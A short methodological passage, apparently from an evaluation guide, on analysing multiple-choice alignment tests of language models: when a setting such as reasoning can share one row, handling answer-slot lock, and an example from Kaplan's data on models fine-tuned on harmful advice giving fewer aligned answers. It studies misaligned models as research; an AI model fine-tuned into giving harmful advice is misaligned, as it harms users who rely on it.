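If a setting only stretches or shrinks the gaps between options, the analyst can treat it as noise and keep one row, as long as every model runs at the same setting. If options change order, or the criterion moves more than it does between repeated runs, the setting has changed the model's position. If the model is locked onto one answer slot, its letter choices give little information about the options, so the analyst should leave those answers out and report the lock.

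An analyst can keep one row per version and add a single correction for reasoning if reasoning shifts every version by the same amount. In Kaplan's data, reasoning raised the log odds of an aligned answer by about 1.4 for the version trained on correct advice and by about 2.7 for the version trained on 75% harmful advice. A single correction would misplace at least one of these versions, so they need separate rows for reasoning on and off. With only the 25% version to compare, 30 questions would have been too few to show whether separate rows were necessary.
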